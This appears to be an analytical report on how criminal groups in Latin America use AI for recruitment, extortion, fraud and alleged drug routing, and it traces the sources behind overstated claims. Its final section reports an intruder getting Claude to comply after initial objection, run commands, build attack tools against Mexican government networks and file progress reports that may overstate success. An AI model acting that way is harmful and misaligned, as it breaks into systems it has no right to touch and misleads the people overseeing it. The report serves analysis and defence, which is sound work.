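Ardila believes that governments are failing to protect children from online recruitment. Mexico's experience suggests some reasons. The authorities closed accounts after a scandal, but recruiters could open new ones in minutes. The proposed laws concentrate on force, although much of the online material attracts or deceives recruits. Creating a new offence may not be enough either. Colombia's 2000 criminal code already punishes armed groups for recruiting minors, yet the practice continues. Prosecutors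 still have to identify the person behind an account, who may be in another province or country, and a child's family may live next to the group that took the child.

### The Islamic State's newscasts

Jihadists' use of synthetic media in recruitment propaganda is better documented. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that Islamic State supporters were circulating video bulletins called News Harvest, in which AI-generated presenters read out the group's claims about its attacks. One bulletin celebrated the massacre at a Moscow concert hall that March. *Use of Artificial Intelligence by High Risk Criminal Networks* (Aguilar Antonio, 2025) treats News Harvest as a case of a hierarchical organisation using AI, alongside the CJNG and the Sinaloa Cartel.

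Part of the difference is in what outsiders can see. Analysts can study the presenter's face and speech in a public newscast for as long as a copy exists, but they can see a chatbot's private reply to a boy looking for work only if someone seizes a phone. The groups also have different needs. An AI-generated presenter can't be arrested, which is useful to a scattered movement whose supporters are watched by hostile police. Cartels already have plenty of genuine material because their members film their own convoys and rifles, musicians write songs about them, and sympathisers add more for free. In the first hours after Oseguera's fall in 2026, researchers at El Colegio de México documented posts that supported or justified him and his cartel.

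The existence of a bulletin also doesn't show that it recruited anyone. News Harvest is direct evidence that supporters of an armed group used AI for propaganda, but the evidence on cartel recruitment is so far less direct.

### Where a language model could help

A recruiter first needs an advertisement. A model can write one in seconds, remove the spelling mistakes that might make a reader suspicious and produce 50 versions so that moderators can't block them all by their wording. This saves little work, because a guard's job takes three sentences to describe and the recruiter's Spanish is usually good enough. The model would help more with creating a fake company, because the website, contracts and staff profiles would take a person days.

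Recruiters need translation when they look abroad or in communities that speak another language. Levesque writes that translation tools now handle informal dialects and subcultural slang. A Mexican cartel hardly needs these tools to recruit Spanish speakers in Mexico, though it might need them to approach speakers of an Indigenous language.

AI would probably save recruiters the most work in handling replies. If hundreds of people ask for work under a popular video, someone has to answer them, find out their age and where they live, calm their doubts and arrange the journey. A model could hold the early conversations and pass on only the promising candidates. Unless the recruiter ran an open-weight model privately, this would also carry a greater risk of exposure than writing a single advertisement, because account-level detection could pick out one account asking dozens of young strangers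 whether they can travel alone.

Recruiters could also use a model to choose targets by sorting profiles for signs of debt, loneliness or unemployment. Safety training is more likely to prevent this use, because a request to rank teenagers by how isolated they seem is suspicious in itself. But recruiters may not need a model to find targets, since people who comment on cartel videos have already identified themselves as potential recruits.

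The advertisement remains the hardest step for a model to refuse, because the text alone may not show who is recruiting or why. The pay, training and lodging that the TikTok researchers found are also normal terms for a guard at a remote mine or a long-distance driver. Levesque likewise writes that malicious intent lies in the context, not the content. In 2025, a 17-year-old in Michoacán accepted a false job that promised 7,000 pesos a week, and he was already at a bus station when police reached him.

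Some recruiters use coded language that reveals their purpose. If a user asks for a post with a rooster, the number four and the phrase *trabajo para la maña*, a model that recognizes the code can refuse. El Colegio de México's lists of emojis and hashtags could help other models recognize it. However, this might push recruiters towards plain advertisements, which models lack the context to identify as recruitment by armed groups.

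### Ranking algorithms and poverty

Researchers at El Colegio de México emphasize TikTok's recommendations more than how posts are made. A user who lingers on a video of armed men gets more of the same, until cartel content becomes a regular part of the feed. Recruiters don't have to search for poor or restless teenagers, because the ranking algorithm shows videos to those most likely to watch them. The researchers also point to the lack of decent jobs, schooling and places to belong, but stress that they can't show that any single post caused someone to join. Aguayo and Arroyo Beristain (2025), in *TikTok*, argue that force and bans won't win young people back without prospects that can compete with what the cartels promise.

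The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about recommendations doesn't show what an ordinary teenager sees, because they went looking for cartel videos and one of their accounts had received violent and criminal content since December 2024. Levesque writes that TikTok's feed has been shown to push cartel recruitment to young people in poor communities. One of his sources is the first study, which examined accounts and captions but did not measure who saw them. 5Rights Foundation's *¿A qué pueden estar expuestos las y los adolescentes de México* (2026) used a better design, with simulated profiles based on the online behaviour of real Mexican teenagers. The profiles got onto every platform without a serious age check, and some received potentially harmful material, including content about self-harm and violence. These findings support the general concern about feeds, but the study didn't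 measure exposure to recruiters.

The Mexican evidence best fits the view that social media recommendations and lack of opportunity matter more than generated text, though poverty is only a partial explanation, since most poor teenagers never join a cartel. Recruiters were already approaching children as young as 11 through video games in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The videos that drew applicants relied on songs, trucks and the promise of money, and some contained no offer that a model could have improved. Generated text would matter more if moderators became good at recognising cartel codes, because recruiters could then use a model to invent and test new wording faster than moderators could learn it.

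The families in Guerreros Buscadores have called on TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to verify the job offers that users post. Checking that the employer exists would work equally well whether a person or an AI model wrote the advertisement. It would be hardest on small farms and workshops that hire informally and have no papers to show, which are often the employers that young people without qualifications depend on.

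## Loan-app extortion and other fraud in Latin America

People who are short of money might answer a false job advertisement or download a loan app. In Mexico, tens of thousands of people have complained about apps that lend a small sum, copy the borrower's contacts and photographs, and then use threats and public shaming to collect far more than they lent. The newspaper Publimetro named these lenders *montadeudas* in July 2022, after the *montachoques*, drivers who stage collisions to extort money. *Desmontar a los montadeudas*, by Guerrero Chiprés, Gómez Villaseñor and Miranda, traces the scheme to *gota a gota* lending, a practice of Colombian criminal groups that reached Mexico City's market traders around 2018. The study comes from a citizens' council in the capital that runs a crime-reporting helpline.

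### From a small loan to blackmail

The lenders advertise on social media, promise money within minutes and don't check anyone's credit history. Miguel Santillán's *Tipología “Monta Deudas”* (2024) summarises a study by Mexico's financial intelligence unit of the apps. The advertisements offered between 500 and 20,000 pesos, but the lenders deducted fees and tax in advance, so a borrower who owed 14,000 pesos had received 9,900 at most. Interest ran as high as 85% a week, which would raise that debt to 25,900 pesos after seven days. The lenders also moved the due date earlier without warning, so even borrowers who meant to pay on time missed it.

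To get the loan, borrowers have to give the app access to their contacts, photographs, location and messages. If they fall behind, collectors send them death threats and videos of beheadings and torture. The collectors also make pictures that combine the borrower's photograph with an accusation of fraud or an offer of sexual services, and send them to the borrower's contacts. One man told Publimetro that his household counted about 300 messages and calls in an hour. He borrowed from three more apps to settle a debt of 20,000 pesos and paid more than 80,000 in all.

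The people behind the apps seem to run them as a business, with call centres, front companies and nominee shareholders. The head of Condusef, Mexico's consumer finance agency, blamed criminal gangs in 2022 but didn't name any. Investigators found connections to China, Colombia, Argentina and Peru, and the companies sent money to China, Hong Kong, Costa Rica and the United States for no apparent reason. None of this is evidence that a cartel or another armed group owns the apps.

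Like the fake kidnappers in Puebla, the collectors benefit from the cartels' reputation, but an old torture video is enough for that, so they don't need AI.

### Complaints and prosecutions

The council's helpline received its first report about a loan app in June 2021 and had received 19,207 by the end of August 2023. Women made 58% of the reports. Only 961 victims, about 5%, filed a formal complaint.

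On 17 August 2022, police searched several buildings in Mexico City, arrested 24 people and took down 90 apps, according to NotiPress. Aguilar Antonio writes that police seized more than 700 phones, 400 computers and 15,000 SIM cards in one raid. The council credits the police operations with a 68% fall in reports, from 2,443 in August 2022 to 779 a year later. But August 2022 was an unusual month because Publimetro had just published its series, the president had spoken about the lenders, and the raid prompted more victims to call, with daily reports rising from 48 to as many as 74. Some of the later fall was probably due to the publicity fading.

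The decline didn't last either. Cases in August 2024 were 29% higher than a year earlier, according to Radio Fórmula's *Montadeudas al alza* (2024). Particle.news' *Mexico’s 'Montadeudas' Loan Apps Persist as Hundreds Stay Active* reports that Condusef recorded more than 29,000 reports in 2024, up 80%. In the first 50 days of 2026, Mexico City's cyber police recorded 5,861 reports about the apps, 41% of all the cybercrime reports they received, according to Particle.news' *Loan-Scam Apps Lead Cybercrime Complaints in Mexico City* (2026). These counts come from three different bodies, so they don't form a single trend, but the business has clearly survived the raids.

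Loan apps used for extortion are easy to replace. A police officer told Publimetro in 2022 that his colleagues would find one or two new ones within 24 hours of removing an app. By 2024 the Consejo Ciudadano had listed 1,046 apps, 244 of which were still available from Google's store, as a direct download, or both (Consejo Ciudadano, 2024).

Prosecutors have mostly avoided the question of who sent the threats. The banking regulator concluded that 35 people or companies had posed as financial institutions without a licence, and the finance ministry's lawyers filed 35 criminal complaints on that basis. The financial intelligence unit blocked 24 companies and five people from the banking system and filed a money-laundering complaint against one front company and two of its representatives. Aguilar Antonio says the 35 complaints concerned extortion, fraud, identity theft and misuse of biometric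 data, but Miguel Santillán's account is more specific and cites the relevant article of the banking law. Posing as a bank is also easier to prove, because the advertisement is the evidence. Twenty-three of the people police had arrested in the main operation were released in 2023 to await trial.

### Generated images and automated messages

The best evidence of synthetic media is from May 2022, when a borrower showed Publimetro the threats that four apps had sent him. They included a video of a man with the borrower's face having sex with other men and abusing a girl. The video also reached his daughter through social media. The collectors may have used face-swapping software, which was already available, or pasted his face onto the footage with ordinary editing software. Guerrero Chiprés and colleagues call the video a montage and don't mention a forensic examination. The collectors made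 it six months before ChatGPT was released.

Aguilar Antonio makes the broader claim that the authorities have documented deepfakes of borrowers naked, taking drugs or committing crimes, and that the lenders use bots that pose as officials or lawyers. He describes no individual example, and his only reference for the passage is a finance ministry document, so his claim is a second-hand official statement. Miguel Santillán lists the threats, torture videos and defamatory pictures in some detail but never mentions AI.

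Loan-app collectors could plausibly use AI-generated sexual images to blackmail borrowers. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) reports AI-generated images in recent sexual blackmail cases from every region of the world. Collectors already hold borrowers' photographs, which they could use to make such images. They also don't need a good fake, because an employer or relative who receives it on WhatsApp may not look closely.

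The evidence for automated messages is weaker. Three hundred calls and messages in an hour suggest bulk dialling and messaging software, as do 15,000 SIM cards, but such software is much older than language models. The threats are short and repetitive. A language model would be more useful for answering borrowers who argue, or for writing a convincing letter from a law firm. Yet Mexico City prosecutors dismantled more than 90 call centres between 2022 and 2024, so people were apparently still doing much of this work.

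A third possible use is programming. In 2024 Mike Toro, a retired Colombian police officer who works at a cybercrime research centre, told Diálogo Américas, a magazine of the US military's Southern Command, that AI makes it cheaper for criminal groups to copy their loan apps and rename them for each country. He is probably right, but before AI coding tools became common the lenders were already replacing apps within a day, and changing an app's name and logo takes little programming.

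Safety training would be most likely to stop a model from writing threats, such as a threat to murder someone's children, but criminals need the least help with this part of the scheme because any collector can write one. A request for a loan app that uploads the customer's contact list looks much more ordinary, since some legal lenders have used such data to judge credit risk. This is a context gap, because only the later blackmail makes the app harmful.

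Banks and payment companies could see more of that context. Accounts linked to the scheme moved up to 600 million pesos in a month, although the companies were new and one had a starting capital of 50,000 pesos. Miguel Santillán points out that a search of the public register of lenders would have shown that none of the 24 companies had a licence. An app store could make the same check before listing a lender, and could block lending apps from reading contacts and photographs.

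### A minister's voice from a Bolivian prison

AI allegedly had a more central role in the San Roque case in Bolivia. In February 2025 the education ministry announced that a criminal group had cloned the voice of the minister, Omar Véliz. Aguilar Antonio describes the group, which he calls the San Roque clan, as inmates of a prison in the department of Chuquisaca with accomplices outside. The accomplices posted false openings for government jobs under the ministry's logo. Applicants heard what sounded like the minister explaining the requirements by phone, and paid 3,500 to 5,000 bolivianos in "processing expenses" through a QR code. The money went to accounts that the group had persuaded or paid other people, many of them homeless, to open.

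The reported total is too large for the reported number of victims. Aguilar Antonio, citing the state news agency, gives 19 victims and a total of more than 5 million bolivianos. If all 19 had paid the highest fee, they would have lost 95,000 bolivianos between them. The group would have needed about 1,000 victims to reach 5 million, so either nearly all of them stayed silent, the total includes other frauds, or someone made a mistake. Until the authorities explain the difference, the 5 million figure can't be used to estimate how much the group made with the voice clone.

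Aguilar Antonio doesn't connect the inmates to a group that controls territory, and the victims paid because they wanted a job, not because they were afraid. As in the Metepec case, officials said the callers used software to imitate a trusted voice. The voice clone may have been more useful here than in Metepec, because the prisoners had to sound like a cabinet member to many applicants.

### Timeshares and the Jalisco cartel

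The CJNG has profited from timeshare fraud on a much larger scale. A timeshare gives its owner the use of a holiday flat for a few weeks a year, and many owners find it hard to sell. The fraudster typically claims to have a buyer and asks the owner to pay taxes and fees before a sale that never happens. The US Treasury has imposed sanctions on eight Mexican companies for defrauding American owners to benefit the cartel, according to Diálogo Américas.

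The magazine also gives a figure of $288 million over five years, from an April 2024 newspaper report based on FBI data. The newspaper presented this as the cartel's income, but FBI fraud figures usually add up what victims say they lost. The total may therefore include frauds by other groups, and it leaves out owners who were too embarrassed to report. It is a reasonable indication of the scale of the fraud, but not of the cartel's earnings.

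The claim about AI has much weaker support. Raúl Álvarez, who teaches cybersecurity at Anáhuac University in Mexico, told Diálogo Américas that there is evidence of the CJNG using AI to hide its finances. He didn't describe the evidence, but explained how algorithms could design transactions that banks would find harder to detect. His expert assessment is about money laundering and has no bearing on how the callers deceived the owners.

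AI could help with the calls, since the victims are Americans and the callers need to sound like American brokers or lawyers. But most of the five years had passed before ChatGPT came out, so the fraud was already very profitable without it. The cartel could afford to hire people who spoke good English. A language model or voice software would matter more to a smaller group that can't afford to do so.

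INTERPOL also reports that police arrested a person with alleged ties to Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison, over a $150 million cryptocurrency fraud scheme that laundered money from drugs and extortion. INTERPOL doesn't mention AI in this case.

### Advertisements from Nigeria

Scammers abroad also target Latin Americans. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes accounts, very likely in Nigeria, whose users asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on advertising a sham investment to wealthy people in Latin America through social media. They also asked how to hide their location and avoid the platforms' restrictions, and had the model check their proposed advertisements against one platform's public terms of service.

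This is direct evidence because OpenAI could read the conversations, and it is the only case in this group where there is no serious doubt that a language model was used. OpenAI doesn't report how many people saw the advertisements or lost money, and doesn't connect the users to an armed group. It found that the scam networks it banned that year had mainly used AI to speed up familiar methods, but in this case the model could have given the fraudsters knowledge they lacked about a distant market and its advertising rules.

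Honest advertisers also ask whether their text complies with a platform's rules, so that question is not a warning sign by itself. The request to hide a location is more suspicious, and account-level detection could find accounts that make both requests.

### Brazil's gangs and instant payments

Since 2020 Brazilians have been able to send money within seconds, at any hour, through Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. Fraudsters can therefore move the money on before a victim has second thoughts. It is less clear whether Brazil's large gangs use AI to obtain these payments. Diálogo Américas reports that an earlier INTERPOL assessment, from 2024, named the Primeiro Comando da Capital and its rival Comando Vermelho among groups that were getting further into financial fraud through AI, language models and cryptocurrencies. Because the reported wording groups several technologies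 together, it could be true even if the gangs used only cryptocurrency. Neither this claim nor the Igarapé Institute's remark about voice synthesis in Brazil comes with a specific case.

Fraudsters can get past a bank's security without generative AI. INTERPOL's 2026 assessment describes a group in an unnamed South American country who used stolen data to transfer victims' telephone numbers to their own phones, which gave them the security codes that banks send by text message. They then ordered credit cards in the victims' names. A technician forged fingerprints with a laser, and shopkeepers turned the cards into cash through purchases. A deepfake could similarly defeat a face check, but the group would still have needed the data, the telephone numbers and the shopkeepers.

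### Is AI fraud 4.5 times more profitable?

INTERPOL (2026) said in a March press release that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, but in the full assessment it calls the figure an estimate and credits it to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to a US Senate committee, describes Chainalysis's method. Cryptocurrency payments appear in a public ledger, and the company works out which accounts belong to scams. It also identified Chinese vendors, many of them on the messaging service Telegram, that sell face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Scams with a visible payment link to one of these vendors took $3.2 million on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams with no visible link.

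Both numbers are revenue. To compare profits, Chainalysis would have to subtract wages, advertising, laundering fees and the price of the AI tools, and Burns Koven gives none of these costs. INTERPOL's source therefore does not support the word "profitable".

The bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. A large scam with money to spend is more likely to buy AI tools, and it would probably take in more than a small one even without them. By the same kind of comparison in the testimony, scams that bought ready-made phishing kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Large operations probably buy more of everything, which is a more likely explanation than fake profiles multiplying a scammer's takings by 238.

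Another error could work in the other direction. Scammers who pay for a chatbot by card, or use a free one, leave no trace in the ledger, so Chainalysis counts them among the scams without a link. If AI does raise revenue, this would make its effect look smaller than it is. Comparing each scam's revenue before and after its first AI purchase would be a better test.

The figure of 4.5 may fairly describe large cryptocurrency scams, but it is not evidence about any of the Latin American cases. Burns Koven gives no separate figure for the region. A scam there would count if it took cryptocurrency and Chainalysis had identified it, but the Mexican loan apps used bank transfers and the San Roque clan used QR codes linked to bank accounts. INTERPOL's chapter on the Americas mentions AI only once, about deepfake images that blackmailers use against teenage boys in North America.

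### Fraud and armed groups in Africa

INTERPOL also states that terrorist groups in Africa have been found to rely on fraud, especially cryptocurrency scams, to raise money. Its main example is Operation Catalyst, an investigation of a sham trading platform that paid earlier investors with later investors' money. The scheme reached at least 17 countries, including Cameroon, Kenya and Nigeria, and cost more than 100,000 victims an estimated $562 million.

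The evidence for the link is that several accounts holding large sums were "potentially linked" to terrorist financing in Central Africa. This justifies an investigation, but it is weaker than the general statement. INTERPOL doesn't name the groups or estimate how much of the $562 million reached them. It also describes Nigeria and Cameroon as primary sources of such funding, and says that money traced through a trading platform in East Africa paid for recruitment, but it gives no case that outsiders could check. Police may well have better evidence that they can't publish, so the claim counts as an official statement.

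The example doesn't involve AI either. INTERPOL says that AI makes fraud more profitable and that fraud funds armed groups, but it bases these statements on different cases, so together they don't show that AI has brought those groups any money.

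## The claim that cartels plan drug routes with AI

Since September 2025, news outlets have reported that the CJNG and the Sinaloa Cartel plan drug routes with AI. INTERPOL's warnings about AI and fraud have been used to support this claim, although fraud is a different business. If the claim is true, it would extend AI's role from extortion and fraud to drug trafficking, the cartels' main source of income, which depends far less on calls and messages. The reports trace back to a single study, whose sources for the claim are news articles.

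### What "smart routing" means

Aguilar Antonio writes in a study for EL PACCTO 2.0 that both cartels have adopted "smart routing". He describes this as using navigation and risk-prediction algorithms to avoid checkpoints, estimate crossing times and reduce exposure when moving drugs or people. He adds that regional "digital brokers" often help develop the tools. He makes the claim in four places, but in one he says the cartels manage their routes with generative AI, and in another with predictive algorithms.

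Route planners and chatbots are different kinds of software. A delivery company's route planner assigns each road a value, such as travel time or fuel use, and finds the route with the lowest total. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a method for this in 1959. Machine learning can improve the estimates, for example by predicting traffic, but the planner doesn't need a language model. Proof that a trafficker had used route-planning software would therefore not show that a chatbot had helped.

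The study has a separate chapter on the two cartels but describes no route-planning tool. It lists generated text, cloned voices, deepfakes, automated threats, cryptocurrencies, ways to hide an internet connection and software that collects personal data. Its closest claim is that the cartels use AI to optimise "illicit planning chains", but Aguilar Antonio doesn't name a program, a broker or a shipment.

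He is more careful about the Islamic State. In that chapter, "smart routing" instead means getting propaganda to the right audience and past censors, and he writes that there is no conclusive evidence of it.

### Where the footnotes lead

When Aguilar Antonio first mentions smart routing, he cites an October 2024 feature by BBC Mundo, the BBC's Spanish-language service, on six ways Latin American criminals use AI. He doesn't say who told the BBC about route planning or whether anyone had seen such a tool. For the related claim that the cartels depend on technology brokers, he cites a Europol report on criminal networks in the European Union.

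He later writes that "regional reports" have documented smart routing. The footnote cites one article by Newton, which InSight Crime published on 26 August 2024 and which was republished as *How organized crime is using artificial intelligence* (2024). The article contains nothing about drug routes. It describes four uses of AI: faking voices and images, committing fraud on a larger scale, phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software) and writing harmful software. Newton's examples include Peruvian criminals who imitate the voices of relatives, and groups on the US–Mexico border that pose as organisations searching for missing migrants. These groups ask families for photographs, use them to make fake kidnapping images and demand a ransom.

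A day after Newton's article, the news site Infobae ran a story and, in its headline, credited InSight Crime with findings on how the CJNG uses AI for fraud and extortion. Aguilar Antonio cites this story for the claim that the cartels optimise their routes, and cites it three more times on the CJNG's fraud.

The fraud claims also became stronger as they passed from one source to the next. Newton mentions the CJNG only once, when reporting an INTERPOL warning that it and two Brazilian gangs were active in these types of fraud. Newton introduces the warning by saying that powerful groups "may be getting involved". Aguilar Antonio's chapter describes the CJNG as a pioneer of voice cloning, with specialised units that work from secure servers. Infobae may have added its own reporting, but its headline cites InSight Crime.

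Aguilar Antonio describes the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, as his most comprehensive source. He cites its *Incidente 725* for the claim that the cartels clone relatives' voices. The entry contains one news story, by the American broadcaster NewsNation, about an INTERPOL report on the CJNG's fraud and human trafficking. The entry's summary mentions neither cloned voices nor drug routes. NewsNation and Newton probably both drew on the assessment of financial fraud that INTERPOL (2024) released on 11 March. If so, several of the study's references repeat the same warning.

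The word "trafficking" may have added to the confusion. In the database entry, it means luring people with false job offers and then forcing them to commit crimes. Aguilar Antonio writes about routes for "human and drug trafficking", where it means moving people and goods past the authorities. A writer who had read that cartels use AI for trafficking could confuse the two meanings, although there is no proof that this happened.

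The claim could still be correct. Aguilar Antonio also interviewed officials from nine countries, and one of them may have described a route-planning tool. If he attributed the claim to such an interview, it would count as an official statement. Based on its current footnotes, it is a repetition of press reports, and the article he cites as documentation doesn't support it.

His selection criteria would not have caught the problem. He included cases in which the use of AI was "proven or highly probable", but he applied this test to whole cases instead of individual claims. A cartel would qualify for the study if there was reasonable evidence that it used AI for fraud, and a much weaker claim about drug routes could then be included too.

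### One study, two rounds of news

Mexico Daily Post's *CJNG and Sinaloa Cartel incorporate AI for digital crimes and logistics* (2025), which credits the magazine Proceso, reported that the study "documents" algorithms for modeling drug routes that avoid border controls. It didn't mention that the study's evidence came from news articles. It said the study had appeared in the "official" repository of the European Commission and CERN, the European physics laboratory. The repository is Zenodo, where researchers upload their own work, so publication there doesn't mean that anyone has checked the footnotes.

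The same article's list of AI uses in the study includes the theft of data from an FBI agent's phone, which the US Justice Department attributed to the Sinaloa Cartel. That operation took place in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, and used phone data and Mexico City's street cameras. It is much better documented than the routing claim, but as evidence of hacking and surveillance rather than of generative AI.

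Other outlets then treated the study as part of a broader pattern. *Transnational Crime and Malign State Actors in Latin America*, an article in the US military's magazine Diálogo, cites it when describing AI as a real and dangerous tool for crime. Small Wars Journal's *AI and the Rewiring of Organized Crime* (2026), a short introduction to a video by the Mexican broadcaster Milenio, refers to a "growing body of evidence" that both cartels are building AI into their core operations. Evidence can appear to grow because more people repeat the same study.

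The study made news again on 22 August 2026, when El Imparcial's *Cómo el crimen organizado utiliza la Inteligencia Artificial* reported that a study from UNAM, Mexico's national university, had revealed how criminals use AI to clone relatives' voices and optimise drug routes. A reader who remembered the European study from the previous September could easily have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

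It was almost certainly the same study. On the same day, Quezada (2026) reported in *¿Cómo usan la IA las organizaciones criminales?* that Aguilar Antonio, a professor at UNAM, had presented his work that week at a Mexican institute for security and defence studies. Quezada identifies the work as the one Aguilar Antonio wrote for EL PACCTO 2.0, with the same title. Both newspapers describe the same two cartels using navigation algorithms, language models and financial technology. Quezada also reprints the passage about smart routing without its footnotes, so readers can't see that it depends on older press articles about fraud.

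Aguilar Antonio was more cautious at the presentation than in his study, and the study's evidence better fits what he said at the presentation. In the study, he writes that hierarchical groups such as the cartels no longer seek territorial control in the classical sense, and that scripts and deepfakes have in many cases replaced the AK-47. According to Quezada, he told the audience that AI complements what these groups already do, and that they work through territorial control, intimidation and physical violence.

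### Drones and satellite links

Traffickers use new technology to move drugs, and some of this use is well documented. Much of the evidence concerns vehicles and communications, which news coverage often lists alongside AI. For example, Periódico Zócalo's *De TikTok a Starlink* groups satellite technology, armed drones, AI and biometric systems as tools of armed groups in the Americas. Good evidence for one item on such a list can make the others seem well documented too.

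The closest evidence for the routing claim involves drones. El punto crítico's *Despliegan grupos criminales mayor tecnología aérea* (2026), citing the Washington Post, describes a US government assessment that criminal groups use drones to watch police operations and find smuggling routes along the US border. US commanders credit laser weapons with bringing down 11 drones linked to cartels. Periódico Zócalo's *Narcodrones* cites a study from Towson University in Maryland that counted about 220 security incidents in Mexico between 2021 and 2025 involving drones controlled by criminal organisations. The CJNG was responsible for more of them than any other group. In these cases the drones provide an aerial camera or weapon, and a person can use the images to choose a route.

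In 2025, the Colombian navy intercepted a semi-submersible, a boat that travels mostly under water. The newspaper article that Aguilar Antonio cites describes it as remote-controlled, but he writes that Colombian groups have developed "fully autonomous" semi-submersibles controlled by satellite. A boat that a person steers by satellite is not fully autonomous. Traffickers who use remote control don't need a crew on board, who could be arrested and talk. Remote control doesn't require a language model, so a chatbot's safeguards wouldn't prevent it.

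Some trafficking technology also leaves direct evidence. The navy could seize and inspect the boat, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is much easier to delete.

### Why missing evidence proves little

Aguilar Antonio cites no direct evidence that cartels plan routes with AI, such as a chat history on a seized phone, testimony from a trafficker who had used such a tool, charges against a broker who sold one, or an AI company's report on accounts it had banned. Newton and the database entry are about other crimes, so none of these sources shows a trafficker using a language model for logistics.

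Some traffickers may still have done so. As in the Metepec case, prosecutors can usually prove the crime without showing what software the defendants used. Carlos Solar, a cybersecurity expert at RUSI, a British defence institute, told Newton that most police agencies in the region have more intelligence on traditional criminal organisations. They may know a cartel's leaders and warehouses well but pay little attention to its software.

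Some uses of AI to plan routes would leave little evidence. A trafficker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer creates no records at an AI company. A driver who follows an ordinary navigation app, which may use machine learning to predict travel times, leaves the same traces as any commuter. Some talk of smart routing may refer only to these apps. Cartel drivers almost certainly use them, but it would be misleading to call that a new criminal capability.

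A lack of evidence would be a stronger reason to doubt the bigger versions of the claim than the smaller ones. One smuggler could ask a chatbot for help and delete the conversation. But if two large cartels had made AI route planning part of their core operations, many drivers, coordinators and brokers would know about it, and some would eventually be arrested or testify. If several years of major trials revealed no trace of such a system, that would be a good reason to doubt it existed.

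### What a model could and couldn't do for traffickers

A language model could ease some of the office work involved in trafficking. Traffickers' front companies need contracts, invoices and professional emails. Buyers and suppliers may need translation, for example when a Mexican group deals with Chinese chemical sellers. A model could also turn messages into a timetable or a table of payments.

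For a large cartel, most of this would only save time. Quezada quotes Aguilar Antonio as saying the cartels now need accountants, financial experts and programmers as well as gunmen, and a group that can pay such people can also pay an interpreter. A smaller group would gain more, but it would still need a buyer and a dependable partner abroad, which it can't get through good paperwork.

The one official claim about documents comes from the US National Counterterrorism Center, which warns in a report that criminal organisations make official documents to strengthen their trafficking and fraud networks. Rodríguez (2026) covers the report in *Cárteles ya usan IA para extorsionar y falsificar identidades en la frontera*. This is closer to logistics than anything in Newton's article, but forging an identity is a different task from planning a route.

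Whether a drug shipment gets through depends mainly on dealings between people. An official may take a bribe to let it pass, and software can't make that official keep the bargain. A group that controls a road may demand a tax or attack a rival's convoy. Traffickers rely on lookouts and informants to learn which officer is on duty or which commander has changed sides, and much of this information is never written down.

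This also limits what risk-prediction software could do. A delivery company can learn from millions of ordinary trips, most of which it records accurately. A trafficking group has far fewer trips to learn from, and the police change their methods in response to traffickers. The software could calculate a route within seconds, but the risk estimates would still come mostly from people on the ground.

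Route-planning software has become easier to write. Newton wrote in 2024 that the best language models could not yet write complicated programs by themselves. They now can, so a group without a skilled programmer could probably use one to build a basic route planner. But commercial route planners already existed, and the missing local information would be as hard to get as before.

Safety training can teach a model to recognise a request to plan a drug shipment, because the purpose is explicit. Office tasks are harder for the model to judge without more context, because an honest exporter and a trafficker's front company could ask for the same invoice. A customs officer who knows that the company has no warehouse is better placed to spot the front.

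## The theft of Mexican government records with commercial AI models

From late December 2025, an unidentified person writing in Spanish used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to attack Mexican public bodies. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that discovered the theft, says the intruder took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents tied to 195 million taxpayer records. Researchers have the intruder's conversations with the models, whereas nobody has published a conversation in which a cartel plans a drug route with a chatbot. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, reprinted Bloomberg's report on the discovery in February 2026.

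Claude at first objected but later complied. It ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

### How many agencies, and for how long

Counts of the victims range from six to ten, partly because they cover different periods. *Vibe Hacking*, by Trend Micro, a security company that studied the same intruder, counts six government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. The February news report named eight: the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, by Thailand's government cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT, gives at least ten, including a financial institution. Gambit's full report followed in April and covers at least nine public-sector organisations, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used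 Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026). Nine is the best figure because it comes from the longest analysis. It may differ from ThaiCERT's count only because it leaves out the financial institution.

The end date also changed. Gambit first described about a month of activity, but by April it had extended this to mid-February, or roughly seven weeks. Live Science gives two and a half months, which would fit a mid-February end only if the intrusion had begun at the start of December. Live Science also describes a small group of people, while Expert Insights describes a single operator. Nobody has identified who was responsible, so either could be right.

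The figure of 195 million can't be a count of living people, because Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants. A tax register also contains companies, and presumably dead taxpayers and duplicates. If the intruder copied every record and nothing else, 150 gigabytes would allow about 770 bytes for each, which is enough for a name, an address and a few numbers but not for years of tax returns, unless the files were compressed. Expert Insights reports that the intruder also built a tool for looking up government data in real time, so he or she may not have needed to copy every record.

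### What the logs establish

Gambit had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic, since it published its first findings alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding. But two other companies have examined the evidence. Trend Micro found a server holding the conversations, which the intruder had left open to the internet, and matched its technical traces to those in Gambit's report. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility, most of them programs written by AI. Dragos worked with Gambit, so its report is a less independent check than Trend Micro's findings, but together they show beyond reasonable doubt that the intruder used AI.

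The evidence for the size of the theft is weaker. Trend Micro confirms that the intruder stole data in some of the attacks but gives no total. Some of the evidence also comes from the models' own progress reports, which can include successes that didn't happen.

AI generated about 75% of the commands that the intruder ran remotely, according to Expert Insights. Dragos found no new techniques, but found that Claude wrote and repaired tools within hours that would normally have taken days or weeks. At the water utility, Claude also identified a possible route to the systems that control physical equipment, a subject the intruder seemed to know little about, but the attempt to get in failed. Trend Micro stresses that a person supervised the work and interrupted the model when it went off course.

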